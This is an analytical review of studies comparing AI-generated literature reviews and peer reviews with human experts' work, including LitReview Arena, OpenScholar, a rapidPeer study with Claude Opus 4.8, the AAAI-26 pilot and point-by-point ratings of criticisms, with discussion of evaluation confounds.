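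A small trial with biology topics supports their conclusion better. The agents' drafts trailed the human drafts by 536 points on structure and 485 on research suggestions, but by only 246 on coverage and 130 on support for claims. Zhao and colleagues suggest that biology reviews are harder to organise because they have to connect evidence about molecules, cells and whole organisms and weigh competing explanations. They don't report how many judgements the trial included.

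Two systems built for this kind of work came much closer to the human drafts. On a subset of the topics, LangChain's Open Deep Research trailed by 80 points overall, which implies it would win about 39% of matches. On structure it trailed by only 12 points, which is practically level. SurveyForge, a system for writing surveys, trailed by 107 points overall and 38 on structure. Both systems trailed most on coverage and support for claims.

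The subset may have been easier for models, since the average agent also trailed by less on it, 401 points instead of 487. The number of matches is again missing. Still, the result makes it doubtful that organising a field is beyond current models.

### Who wrote the human drafts

Zhao and colleagues call the human drafts expert-written, but they don't say who wrote them, how long the writers took or how long the drafts were. The most likely candidates are the published surveys that supplied the topics, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The meaning of the 77% win rate for human drafts depends heavily on where those drafts came from.

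If the drafts came from those surveys, the human text set the scope of the question. A survey on validation metrics covers whatever its authors decided to include, but a model receives only a short topic label and has to guess the scope. It might write a good review of a slightly different subject and be rated lower on coverage.

The human-written surveys would also be unusually strong. A survey cited more than 50 times within a few years has often taken several specialists months to write, and other researchers have already found it useful. If evaluators preferred such a survey to a model's, that wouldn't show that the model writes worse reviews than a typical expert.

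Blinding would also be difficult. Zhao and colleagues matched experts to topics they knew well, and an expert on a topic has probably read its most cited surveys. An expert who recognised a survey would know that a human wrote it and that the field already valued it.

Evaluators could also guess the source from a text's length. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 5,500 tokens per topic, so its drafts can't have been much longer than 4,000 words, while published surveys often run to more than 10,000. Zhao and colleagues don't describe any step to make the drafts similar in length or format. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledged that pairwise preferences don't fully separate writing style from substance, but the published version omits this.

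*OmniScientist* (2025) analyses votes on ScienceArena, the wider platform that *LitReview Arena* belongs to, and finds that the number of citations was almost decisive when one literature review had far more than the other. Reviews that cited fewer papers but discussed them in more depth often lost. The paper gives no figures for this effect, and the experts in *LitReview Arena* had instructions not to equate more citations with better coverage. Still, a published survey may cite hundreds of papers, which would help it even with voters who never checked whether the citations were relevant.

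The models could also have benefited because the surveys were already published. Some models had probably seen them in training, and an agent could have found the survey online and borrowed its structure. The paper mentions no measure to prevent this.

If experts instead wrote the drafts specially for the platform, from the same one-line instruction as the models, most of these objections would not apply. The win rate would then be strong evidence that experts write better literature reviews than the models tested.

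Comparing each model's draft with a different survey on the same topic would be a simple way to reduce the uncertainty. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) describes a test with five human-written surveys per topic, which can also show how much human surveys differ. Its own system, IterSurvey, ranked above the human surveys on 60% of topics. That figure isn't comparable with the expert votes in *LitReview Arena*, because a ranking shows what experts prefer only if experts did the ranking.

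### Short answers to research questions

For *OpenScholar*, twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and answered them using papers they found through ordinary search engines. They were not allowed to use language models. All had at least three years of research experience and had published in their field. Writing each question and answer took 56 minutes on average, and a typical answer was about 330 words long.

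Sixteen experts then compared these answers with answers from three systems. The first was GPT-4o without search. The second, OpenScholar-8B, combined a search system with a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The third combined the same search system with GPT-4o. Twelve of the evaluators had also written answers, but none judged an answer to their own question.

| System | System's answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred | System's win rate without ties |
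|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

Evaluators preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer in 51% of cases and the expert's in 37%, and the other 12% were ties. With 108 questions, the margin of error on the win rate without ties is about ten percentage points, so OpenScholar-8B's lead could be due to chance. The results for the other two systems are too far from 50% to be explained by chance.

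Length is another possible reason for the small model's lead. Its answers were twice as long as the human ones, and in the NeurIPS trial, padding that nearly tripled a review's length was enough to produce a 64% win rate. OpenScholar with GPT-4o wrote even longer answers, 2.4 times the human length. To test whether this explained its success, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o cut the system's answers to 50 of the questions down to about 333 words and repeated the comparison. Evaluators preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, against 77% for the full-length answers, so the preference for this system had little to do with length.

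The evaluators also rated each answer separately, but these ratings seem to have depended partly on the answer beside it. The reported differences imply that evaluators rated 84% of the human answers useful when the alternative came from GPT-4o alone, but only 58% of the same answers useful when it came from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Different evaluators may account for some of this gap, but an expert who has just read a fuller answer probably also notices more of what the shorter one omits. A rating of "useful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluator compared the text with.

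Evaluators spent about five minutes on each evaluation, which is enough to see what an answer covers but hardly enough to check its sources. In a sample of 59 written explanations, they gave coverage as a reason for their choice in 29%, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in only 9%. Some evaluators still noticed that the systems cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which answers seemed more informative than of which were more accurate.

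### What search changed

On a five-point scale, evaluators rated answers by GPT-4o alone 0.4 points higher than the experts' for organisation but 0.2 points lower for coverage. With OpenScholar, GPT-4o scored 0.9 points higher than the experts for coverage, so its main problem seems to have been that it didn't have the papers.

For computer science questions, GPT-4o on its own cited an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 did not exist. In biomedicine, 5.0 of 5.2 did not exist. An answer therefore contained about one real paper in computer science and usually none in biomedicine. OpenScholar-8B cited more papers in both fields, and all of them were real.

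OpenScholar prevents this by making the model write from passages it has found. It searches a collection of 45 million papers, divided into blocks of 250 words, and adds results from a scholarly search engine and the web. A second program, the reranker, scores each passage's relevance to the question and selects the best ones, at most three from any paper. The language model then writes a draft with citations and up to three suggestions for improving it. If a suggestion points to missing material, the system searches again before revising. Finally, the model checks that claims that need a source have one.

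The system therefore gives GPT-4o both access to papers and several chances to improve its answer. Asai and colleagues measured these effects step by step in a separate test with 100 computer science questions. Other experts had listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model scored the answers against these lists.

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 41.9 | 45.0 |
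| Passages from a simple search | 46.7 | 52.4 |
| Full OpenScholar system | 51.1 | 57.7 |

The last figure for Llama also includes its special training. Adding a simple search gave GPT-4o more than half of its total gain. When Asai and colleagues removed only the reranker from the full system, GPT-4o's score fell back to 52.4, so choosing the right passages also mattered. Removing the rounds of revision lowered the score less, to 55.1.

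The small model with a simple search scored slightly higher than GPT-4o without one, so in that comparison access to papers helped more than a better model. But the same search raised GPT-4o's score by 7.4 points and the small model's by 4.8. A stronger model apparently gets more out of the papers it receives, so the effects of access and reasoning can't simply be added together. The scoring also favored systems that could search, because 40% of each score depended on general qualities that included citations.

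On the 108 questions that the experts judged, a model judge gave GPT-4o's answers 4.01 out of 5 without search, 4.03 with a simple search and 4.51 with the full system. This suggests that most of the improvement came from better selection and revision. The experts never saw the version with a simple search, so their votes can't show how much of the rise from 32% to 70% came from access to search alone.

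*OpenScholar* appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) gives the same three win rates, so they are still results for the original models despite the later publication date. The team is working on a successor, DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and is meant to give more comprehensive answers.

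### Why search was not enough for full reviews

The agents in *LitReview Arena* could search too, but the human drafts still beat them. Search probably helped, since agents were rated 460 points higher on average than models writing directly. But the agents ran on different models, so the gap also reflects differences between the models. A fair test would run the same model with and without search, as Asai and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

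The choice of model can matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote directly, yet its coverage rating was about 250 points higher than those of OpenAI Deep Research and Qwen Deep Research, enough to win about four matches in five. More computation didn't reliably help the agents either. GPT-5.2 beat Sonar Deep Research overall with about an eighth as many tokens.

Researchers can test whether a model can make sense of papers by choosing the papers for it. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) comes close to this test. It describes one review for which the model selected the most relevant papers and another for which people selected them. The main fault of both reviews was that they discussed the papers in very general terms. The fully automatic review seemed competent at first, and a reader who didn't know the subject could easily have taken it for real scholarly work. This is a single case,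 and the people judging the reviews had helped to produce some of them. But it supports the view that a model may not write anything specific about papers even when it is given the right ones.

Evaluators without expert knowledge are also more likely to miss generality. *Deep Research Agents* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which several agents reviewed research on using the eye to detect diseases elsewhere in the body. OpenAI Deep Research wrote the best draft, and non-experts could hardly tell it from a human review. In *LitReview Arena*, where the judges were specialists, the same product had the lowest rating of the four agents, which implies that it would beat a human draft in about one of a hundred matches. The topics and human texts differed, but non-specialist evaluators could easily have missed a gap of this size.

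The two studies also differ in task and human effort. A 330-word answer can win by including a few more relevant findings, which a search system is good at finding. A literature review on a whole field has to leave out most of what a search returns and explain how the rest fits together. OpenScholar's experts spent about an hour on each question and answer, while the human drafts in *LitReview Arena* may have taken months. The same model could therefore beat the expert answers in OpenScholar and lose to the human drafts in *LitReview Arena*.

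In medicine, *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (Sollini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) also favors human authors for writing a systematic review, a type of literature review that follows a fixed procedure for finding and assessing studies. Some newer evaluations compare only AI systems. For *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts compared four medical research systems, including OpenAI Deep Research, on 100 questions. They picked DeepER-Med's answer as the best or one of the best in 60 cases. This helps a doctor choose between the four systems but doesn't show whether any of them answers as well as a specialist.

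Experts preferred human literature reviews, while some recent studies of peer review favour the models. The age of the models can't explain this difference, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both kinds of comparison. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer review, a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms held up than of the top-rated human reviewers' criticisms, but in *LitReview Arena* experts clearly preferred the human drafts. Either GPT-5.2 is better at reviewing one paper than at organising a field, or the human drafts in *LitReview Arena* set a much higher standard than journal reviewers do.

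## Reviews by the models of 2025 and 2026 against reviews by experts

Evaluators have mostly preferred the newest models' reviews to experts' reviews. The margin is largest in King and Worthington's study, where a model judge never preferred the human review. It is smaller when people judge, and in one study authors preferred the combined comments of about three experts to a single AI review.

### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

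Most journal reviewers work unpaid and in a hurry, so a model could beat them only because they had too little time. King and Worthington wanted to compare a model with people at their best, so they used rapidPeer, which Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science created and later opened to several other institutions. Specialists in the field choose each reviewer from outside the author's institution. The reviewer doesn't know who wrote the paper and has to read all of it and write at least one and a half to two pages. Reviewers who do well can expect more paid work.

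Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving their review, 65 rated its quality high or very high, although satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The study covers all 124 eligible manuscripts that rapidPeer received from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two reviews, for a total of 134 reviews. King and Worthington believe that people wrote all the reviews, since many are older than ChatGPT and neither the style nor the quality changed over time.

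Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with web search and a prompt written for the purpose. *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes this prompt. Under it, the model had to look for earlier work that the authors had missed, cite only papers it had actually found, begin with the two or three most important problems, and leave out compliments and padding. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging began and did not adjust it to the judge's scores.

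### What GPT-5.5 preferred

The judge, GPT-5.5, first used the manuscript to decide which of seven areas applied, such as methods, sources, or figures and tables. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It judged every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

The AI review written with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the two reviews changed. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one of the paper's figures seems to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain. It hardly matters, because the human review won no pairs on either count.

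Claude won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% of those on theory, on framing and on communication. Its average score was 8.7, against 6.0 for the human reviewers.

Claude's lead over the human reviewers was widest for sources (9.55 against 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95). Human reviewers scored low on figures partly because many didn't mention them. But a reviewer may not mention a figure because nothing is wrong with it, and still gets a lower score when each area is scored separately. Claude's lead on sources depended heavily on web search, without which it won only 62% of the comparisons in that area.

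Search and the special prompt explain little of Claude's overall lead. With no tools and the same instructions as the human reviewers, Claude still averaged 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026, about two points above the human average. The similar scores also make it unlikely that Claude did well because it had seen the published versions of older papers in training.

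### What the editors preferred

Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews. According to Turner, they didn't know that a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), and one editor chose it all ten times.

By Lee's rule, about 20 judgements would be enough to detect a preference this strong, so the small sample of 30 is less of a weakness than the fact that it covers only ten manuscripts. Two editors made the same choice 80% of the time. If this is the average over the three possible pairs of editors, they disagreed on three manuscripts, and the majority preferred the human review for only one of the ten. A majority for the AI review on the other nine is unlikely to be chance (P = .02), but the share of all rapidPeer manuscripts on which such editors would prefer the AI review could be anywhere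 from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another. 新智元 finds this striking, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-5.5 judges like an editor, because GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review. Its agreement with the editors is therefore about the share of their votes that went to the AI. A judge that always chose the AI review without reading either text would have agreed with them about as often.

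### Length, style and the missing manuscript

King and Worthington ran about ten kinds of checks on the result. To test whether length explained it, they looked at the 44 pairs in which the two reviews were of similar length. GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in all 44, so length evidently doesn't fully explain the preference. Two thirds of the pairs did differ in length, though, and length can matter a great deal for other measures. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that model reviews contain more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than a single human review does. Most of this advantage disappeared after the researchers took length into account, since a longer review covers more.

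To test whether GPT-5.5 preferred AI prose, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Wording alone therefore does not explain GPT-5.5's judgments.

Claude and GPT models also swapped roles, so that each both wrote and judged reviews. In 416 comparisons, the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time with either judge, and the human review usually ranked last of five.

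Another check used only the top-scoring 40% of human reviews, and then only the 28 of these whose scores came closest to the AI's. None of the 28 beat the AI's review, and the closest scored 0.7 points lower. If GPT-5.5 assigned the scores itself, as seems likely, this mostly shows that the judge was consistent. Having a person choose the best human reviews would have made the test tougher.

The most serious gap in the original design was that GPT-5.5 made its overall choice without seeing the manuscript, so it could not have detected when a persuasive criticism was about something the paper never did. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that King and Worthington later repeated the comparison and gave GPT-5.5 the manuscript too. The model still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and did not choose the human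 review in both presentation orders for any pair.

### Incorrect claims

Because a model can write a persuasive review that misdescribes the paper, King and Worthington also checked what the reviews said about the manuscripts. For Claude, they used the version written without tools. They split each review into claims, and a model then compared each claim with the manuscript without knowing who had made it. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, such as a complaint that the authors hadn't tested the robustness of their results when Section 5 describes such tests.

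| | Human reviews | Claude's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of claims | 956 | 1,039 |
| Wrong claims | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The error rate in the human reviews was almost three times as high as in Claude's, even though Claude's reviews made more claims. Its 1,039 checks cover 959 distinct claims, or nearly eight per review, while the human reviews had about seven. The human error rate is likely higher because people forget details of a long paper by the time they write the review, while a model can still take the whole text into account.

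The checking model seems to have been reliable. People checked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. King and Worthington also reversed the meaning of 258 sentences by changing a few words in each. The model flagged all of them and accepted an equal number of true sentences.

This check catches only statements that contradict the manuscript, so it misses bad advice, such as a recommendation to use an unsuitable statistical test. Claims that the model couldn't verify counted toward the total but not as errors, so a reviewer who made many of them would look more accurate than one who made few.

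Claude's reviews with web search cited 651 works with a standard identifier, and all of them existed. In a sample of 100 citations whose relevance the checkers could assess, 99 fitted the point Claude was making. Two years earlier, in *OpenScholar*'s test, GPT-4o without search had invented most of the papers it cited.

### What the critics object to

Li objects that a model did most of the judging, and that models think alike. Rewriting the human reviews doesn't fully answer this, because it changed their style but not their arguments. If Claude and GPT-5.5 pick out the same points in a paper and give them the same weight, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's points in any style. The editors' choices are a better answer, since the editors are people and they favored the same side as the model.

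Li doesn't trust the editors' choices either, because the editors hadn't read the manuscripts as closely as an author or reviewer would. According to EconoTimes, they hadn't read them at all. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' topics. The check of claims makes it less likely that false statements misled the editors. But if both reviews missed a paper's main flaw, or only the human reviewer recognised how serious it was, the editors probably wouldn't have known. GPT-5.5 might have missed it too, even with the manuscript.

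Erz finds a win rate of nearly 100% suspicious in itself, because research rarely produces such clear results. The rate does need an explanation, but the difference in quality doesn't have to be large. A judge that always applies the same standard will pick the better text every time, even if it is only slightly better. A judge with a consistent bias could also produce such a rate. Human judges are less consistent. Under the simple model of random disagreement used earlier for *SciArena*, evaluators who agree with each other 80% of the time pick the better text about 89% of the time. The editors' 87% is therefore close to the rate expected if the AI review were better in every pair.

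Erz also reports that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, although King and Worthington say some were purely qualitative. The result may well not apply to an ethnography or a work of history. Another complaint is that a language model chose the areas for comparing the reviews, and nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. This weakens the results for individual areas more than the overall result, because the editors chose between whole reviews.

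Even so, Erz praises the robustness checks and agrees that models are excellent at reviewing papers. The dispute is mainly over whether people should therefore stop reviewing them.

King and Worthington concede that they didn't measure how much the reviews improved the papers, and that more evidence is needed beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. Li makes a related complaint, that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal review cycle, where authors must spend time answering each weak suggestion.

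King also has a conflict of interest, because he directs the institute that runs rapidPeer. He and Worthington disclosed their role in the service and noted that the findings don't favour it. They are right, since a model outperformed the service's paid reviewers in the study.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

In the autumn of 2025, AAAI added 22,977 AI reviews to real submissions, each alongside at least two human reviews. Asking a model for a review in a single prompt had given poor results, so *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* used a system that worked in stages. Five of them looked for problems with the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It produced all the reviews in less than a day at a cost of under a dollar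 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

The stages improved error detection. The team had a model plant 783 errors in published papers, and the full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The low score on significance matches the participants' most frequent criticism in 320 written comments on the pilot, which was that the AI reviews judged the novelty and importance of papers badly.

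The survey received 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about that review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The table shows the AI reviews' five largest leads and the three criteria on which the human reviews did better.

| Criterion | Better rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
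| Finding technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points not considered before | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggestions for presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggestions for research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews caught more errors and also made more. The second finding conflicts with King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims. The AAAI system ran on an earlier model, and written feedback on it mentions misread equations and tables. Respondents also gave their impressions, while King and Worthington checked each claim against the manuscript.

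Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Authors were almost evenly split on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had missed (34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed).

### Who answered the survey

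Participation was voluntary, and very few eligible people responded. Only 2,009 of the responses were about AI reviews, so at least 91% of the AI reviews received no response. Authors sent 575 of the 2,009, so they rated the AI reviews of at most 2.5% of the papers.

Self-selection is less of a problem for the comparison than for the 53.9%, provided it affects both kinds of review equally. If people who answer surveys rate every review generously, subtracting one average from the other cancels out that generosity.

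The bias from who chose to respond doesn't cancel out if people had different reasons for rating human and AI reviews, and the response counts suggest that they did. Authors sent over four times as many responses about human reviews as about AI reviews (2,500 against 575). There were two or more human reviews for each AI review, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Ordinary committee members sent more responses about AI reviews (1,305) than about human reviews (879). An author who was angry with one human reviewer may have filled in the form for that review alone, which would lower the human average. Committee members may have been keen to praise or condemn the AI.

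There is no such comparison to check the 53.9% against. About 71% of the responses about AI reviews came from committee members, who favoured them less strongly than authors did, so a sample with more authors might have given a higher figure. On the other hand, people who thought the AI review was worthless may have skipped the survey, which would have pushed the figure up. Respondents also seem to have been favourable from the start, since 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful. Surveying a few hundred randomly chosen participants, and following up with those who didn't reply, would probably have been more informative than collecting thousands of voluntary responses.

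### Two comparisons in biology and medicine

The cardiology study by Zancanaro and colleagues avoids self-selection, because two editors scored every review without knowing its source. The AI reviews, by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, scored higher than the human reviews on five of the seven criteria. The human reviews came from the journal's files, so they represent ordinary reviewing rather than the paid, carefully organised kind that rapidPeer offers.

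The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14, so close to the maximum that the scale can hardly separate a good review from an outstanding one. If the three models wrote equal shares of the 41 AI reviews, each wrote only about 14, too few to tell which model reviewed best.

In the survey by Lemberger and colleagues, published in *EMBO Reports*, authors instead preferred the human reviews on most qualities. The AI review came from qed, a platform that two of the three researchers had recently founded. The third manages Review Commons, which supplied the human reviews, so the researchers had interests on both sides. They used only papers whose human reviews were not yet public at qed's training cutoff, so qed couldn't have learned from those reviews.

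The authors compared one AI review with the comments of about three people, so the survey doesn't show whether qed did better than a typical panel member.

Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't consider AI reviews better than human ones. That fits Lemberger and colleagues' survey, but not the AAAI pilot, where authors favoured the AI reviews even more than committee members did. The human reviewers' inexperience may explain part of the difference. AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members for its 2026 edition, nearly three times as many as the year before, and conferences that grow this fast have to recruit less experienced reviewers. Authors in the pilot also compared the AI with individual reviewers.

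### InternReviewer and the effect of format

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, to review computer science papers. They rewarded it more for reviews that resembled a human reviewer's in content, had the required sections and length, and cited only papers its search had returned. Annotators then read a paper and two reviews, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better review.

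The table also shows an automatic format score, which is the share of required sections that a review contains, plus 0.5 if the review has 2,000 to 10,000 characters or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. The maximum is 1.5.

| Model | Preferred to the human review | Average format score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 1.46 |
| InternReviewer | 85% | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 80% | 1.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 0.55 |
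| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 25% | 0.44 |

As with the models of early 2024, the choice of model decides whether people or models come out ahead.

Surprisingly, an untrained 30-billion-parameter model did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and format may be the reason. The three models that beat the human reviewers nearly always kept to the required format, while many of the reviews by the other two had the wrong length or lacked required sections. Su and colleagues had several annotators judge each model to even out personal tastes in how a review is organised, but this can't remove a shared preference for tidy reviews.

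The sample was probably small. All ten win rates in the paper, including five for replies to reviews, are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 comparisons per model. GPT-5.2 would then have won 18 of 20, and its true win rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. According to the paper, InternReviewer substantially outperforms the model it was trained from, but its lead of 85% to 80% would be a difference of one comparison.

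GPT-5.2 also often cited papers that its search had not returned, while InternReviewer rarely did. These papers may be real, since the model could have learned of them in training. Annotators still preferred GPT-5.2's reviews, so either the references were mostly sound or few annotators looked them up.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Model | Human text | Evaluators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
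| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | One paid rapidPeer review | GPT-5.5, blind | AI preferred in 132 of 134 pairs, human in none |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | One paid rapidPeer review | Three former editors, blind | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgements |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | AAAI's multi-stage system | Individual conference reviews | Authors and committee members, source known | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
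| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Individual journal reviews | Two editors, blind | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed 1.0 | Comments of about three reviewers | Authors, source known | Humans ahead on five of seven qualities |
| Su and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | One conference review | Annotators | AI preferred in 90% of pairs |
| Su and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | One conference review | Annotators | AI preferred in 25% of pairs |

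The number of human reviewers fits the pattern better than their quality or whether evaluators knew the source of each review. In every comparison that a model won, its review was compared with one human review at a time, and the only human panel in the table beat the AI. Poor human reviewing can't explain the whole pattern, because the rapidPeer reviews were probably the best human reviews in the table and lost by the widest margin. Knowing the source doesn't explain it either, because evaluators knew it in both the AAAI pilot and Lemberger and colleagues' survey, and the results differed.

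None of these studies gave the AI side its own panel. Most of the evaluators lacked either the time or the manuscript they needed to check whether the criticisms were right, unlike the scientists who judged the reviews of *Nature*-family papers.

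## Which criticisms are right: judging reviews point by point

An evaluator may prefer a review because of two excellent criticisms and not notice that three others are false. A win rate doesn't show these errors because it only measures how often evaluators prefer one whole review to another, while the paper's author has to deal with every point. Someone who knows the field has to check each criticism to find out which ones are right.

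Kim and colleagues had their 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms one by one. The 82 papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences, and most came from *Nature Communications*. Each paper had up to three human reviews and one each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### Three questions about each criticism

Kim and colleagues split every review into review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. A scientist from the paper's subfield then answered up to three questions about each item:

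1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Scientists had to answer "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? A typo is marginal, and a point that the reviewer should have left out is not significant.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant at the highest level and well supported.

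The two criticisms of the molecular simulation paper described at the start show how the rule works, although Kim and colleagues print them without their ratings. The human reviewer wanted a comparison with Car–Parrinello dynamics. If the scientist agrees that the comparison belongs in the paper, the criticism is correct. The scientist then decides whether adding the comparison would improve the paper or just be a courtesy to readers. If it would just be a courtesy, the criticism is only marginally significant and can't be fully positive, however good the evidence is.

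The model's objection was that the program doesn't check for a nearly singular matrix. It came with a sentence from the manuscript, the relevant lines of code and a warning from the software's documentation, so it would probably pass the third question easily. But a scientist who doubts that the problem exists would mark the objection "not correct", and the other two questions would then not apply.

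The rule may favor the way people write reviews. The same human reviewer also asked whether the authors would recommend certain more elaborate quantum-chemical methods. A question like this is hard to mark as incorrect because it asserts very little, whereas the models had to make a definite claim in every item.

### More significant points, but more mistakes

The table follows the items through the three questions. It counts ratings, so items from the 27 papers that two scientists assessed count twice. The last column gives the share of fully positive items, averaged across papers so that each paper has equal weight.

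| Reviewer | Items rated | Correct | Also significant | Also well supported | Fully positive, average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 1,066 | 570 | 544 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 716 | 272 | 244 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 260 | 259 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 261 | 260 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 249 | 236 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by 11.6 percentage points on papers with both reviews (95% interval 3 to 20). The other two models' leads could be due to chance.

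GPT-5.2 leads almost entirely because a larger share of its correct items were significant, about 68% compared with 53% for the top-rated human. However, 13% of its items were incorrect, compared with 6% of the human's.

This seems to conflict with King and Worthington's finding that the share of wrong claims is about three times as high in human reviews as in Claude's. But they counted only statements that the manuscript contradicts, while Kim and colleagues' scientists could also reject a criticism as unclear or mistaken for other reasons. King and Worthington also used a newer model and didn't compare it only with the best human reviewer of each paper. In Kim and colleagues' study, an average of 79.1% of the lowest-rated human reviewers' criticisms per paper were correct, a lower share than any of the three models achieved (81.9% to 86.2%). A typical human reviewer may therefore be about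 as accurate as the models.

The scientists agreed least about significance, the question that gave GPT-5.2 its lead. Two scientists rating the same item chose the same level of significance only 59.9% of the time. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of items, but because they considered most items correct, Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 overall and 0.12 for the human items. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by one answer being so common and was 0.82. Both figures are consistent with scientists agreeing that most criticisms are right but often disagreeing about which ones are wrong.

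The ratings were not blind either. Model items had separate headings for the claim and the evidence, and the form labelled them as the work of AI reviewers. Scientists who distrust AI may have rated these items more strictly, while the clear layout of the evidence may have raised the models' ratings on the third question.

### Five items against nine

The limit of five items per model review may have helped the models, which averaged 4.2 items against the humans' 8.8. Kim and colleagues also instructed the models to raise only major issues, put the most important first and drop anything they weren't sure of. Human reviewers had no such instructions, and journals expect them to mention small errors too. Pointing out a typo helps the paper's author but lowers the reviewer's share of significant items.

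Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the models and argue that averaging by paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging does stop long reviews from counting for more than short ones, but one side still submitted only its best points while the other submitted all of its points.

The top-rated human reviewers made about ten points per review, and about five of them were fully positive. If they had picked five of the ten at random, half of those would have been fully positive on average. Picking three fully positive points and two others, which is only slightly better than chance, would have been enough to match GPT-5.2 at 60%.

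The top-rated human beat GPT-5.2 on the number of good criticisms, though not on their share. That reviewer made about 5.0 fully positive points per review, compared with about 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and about 2.2 for the lowest-rated human. This comparison is unfair to the models, which were limited to five points per review. An author with plenty of time would probably learn more from the top-rated human's review, but GPT-5.2's would waste less time.

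The scientists' judgements of whole reviews fall between these two results. They thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 32.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 30.3%. Each model had a slightly or clearly higher share of good items than the top-rated human, so all three should have done better if only that share mattered. The scientists apparently also valued the number of good items, or gave false ones more weight than the combined measure does.

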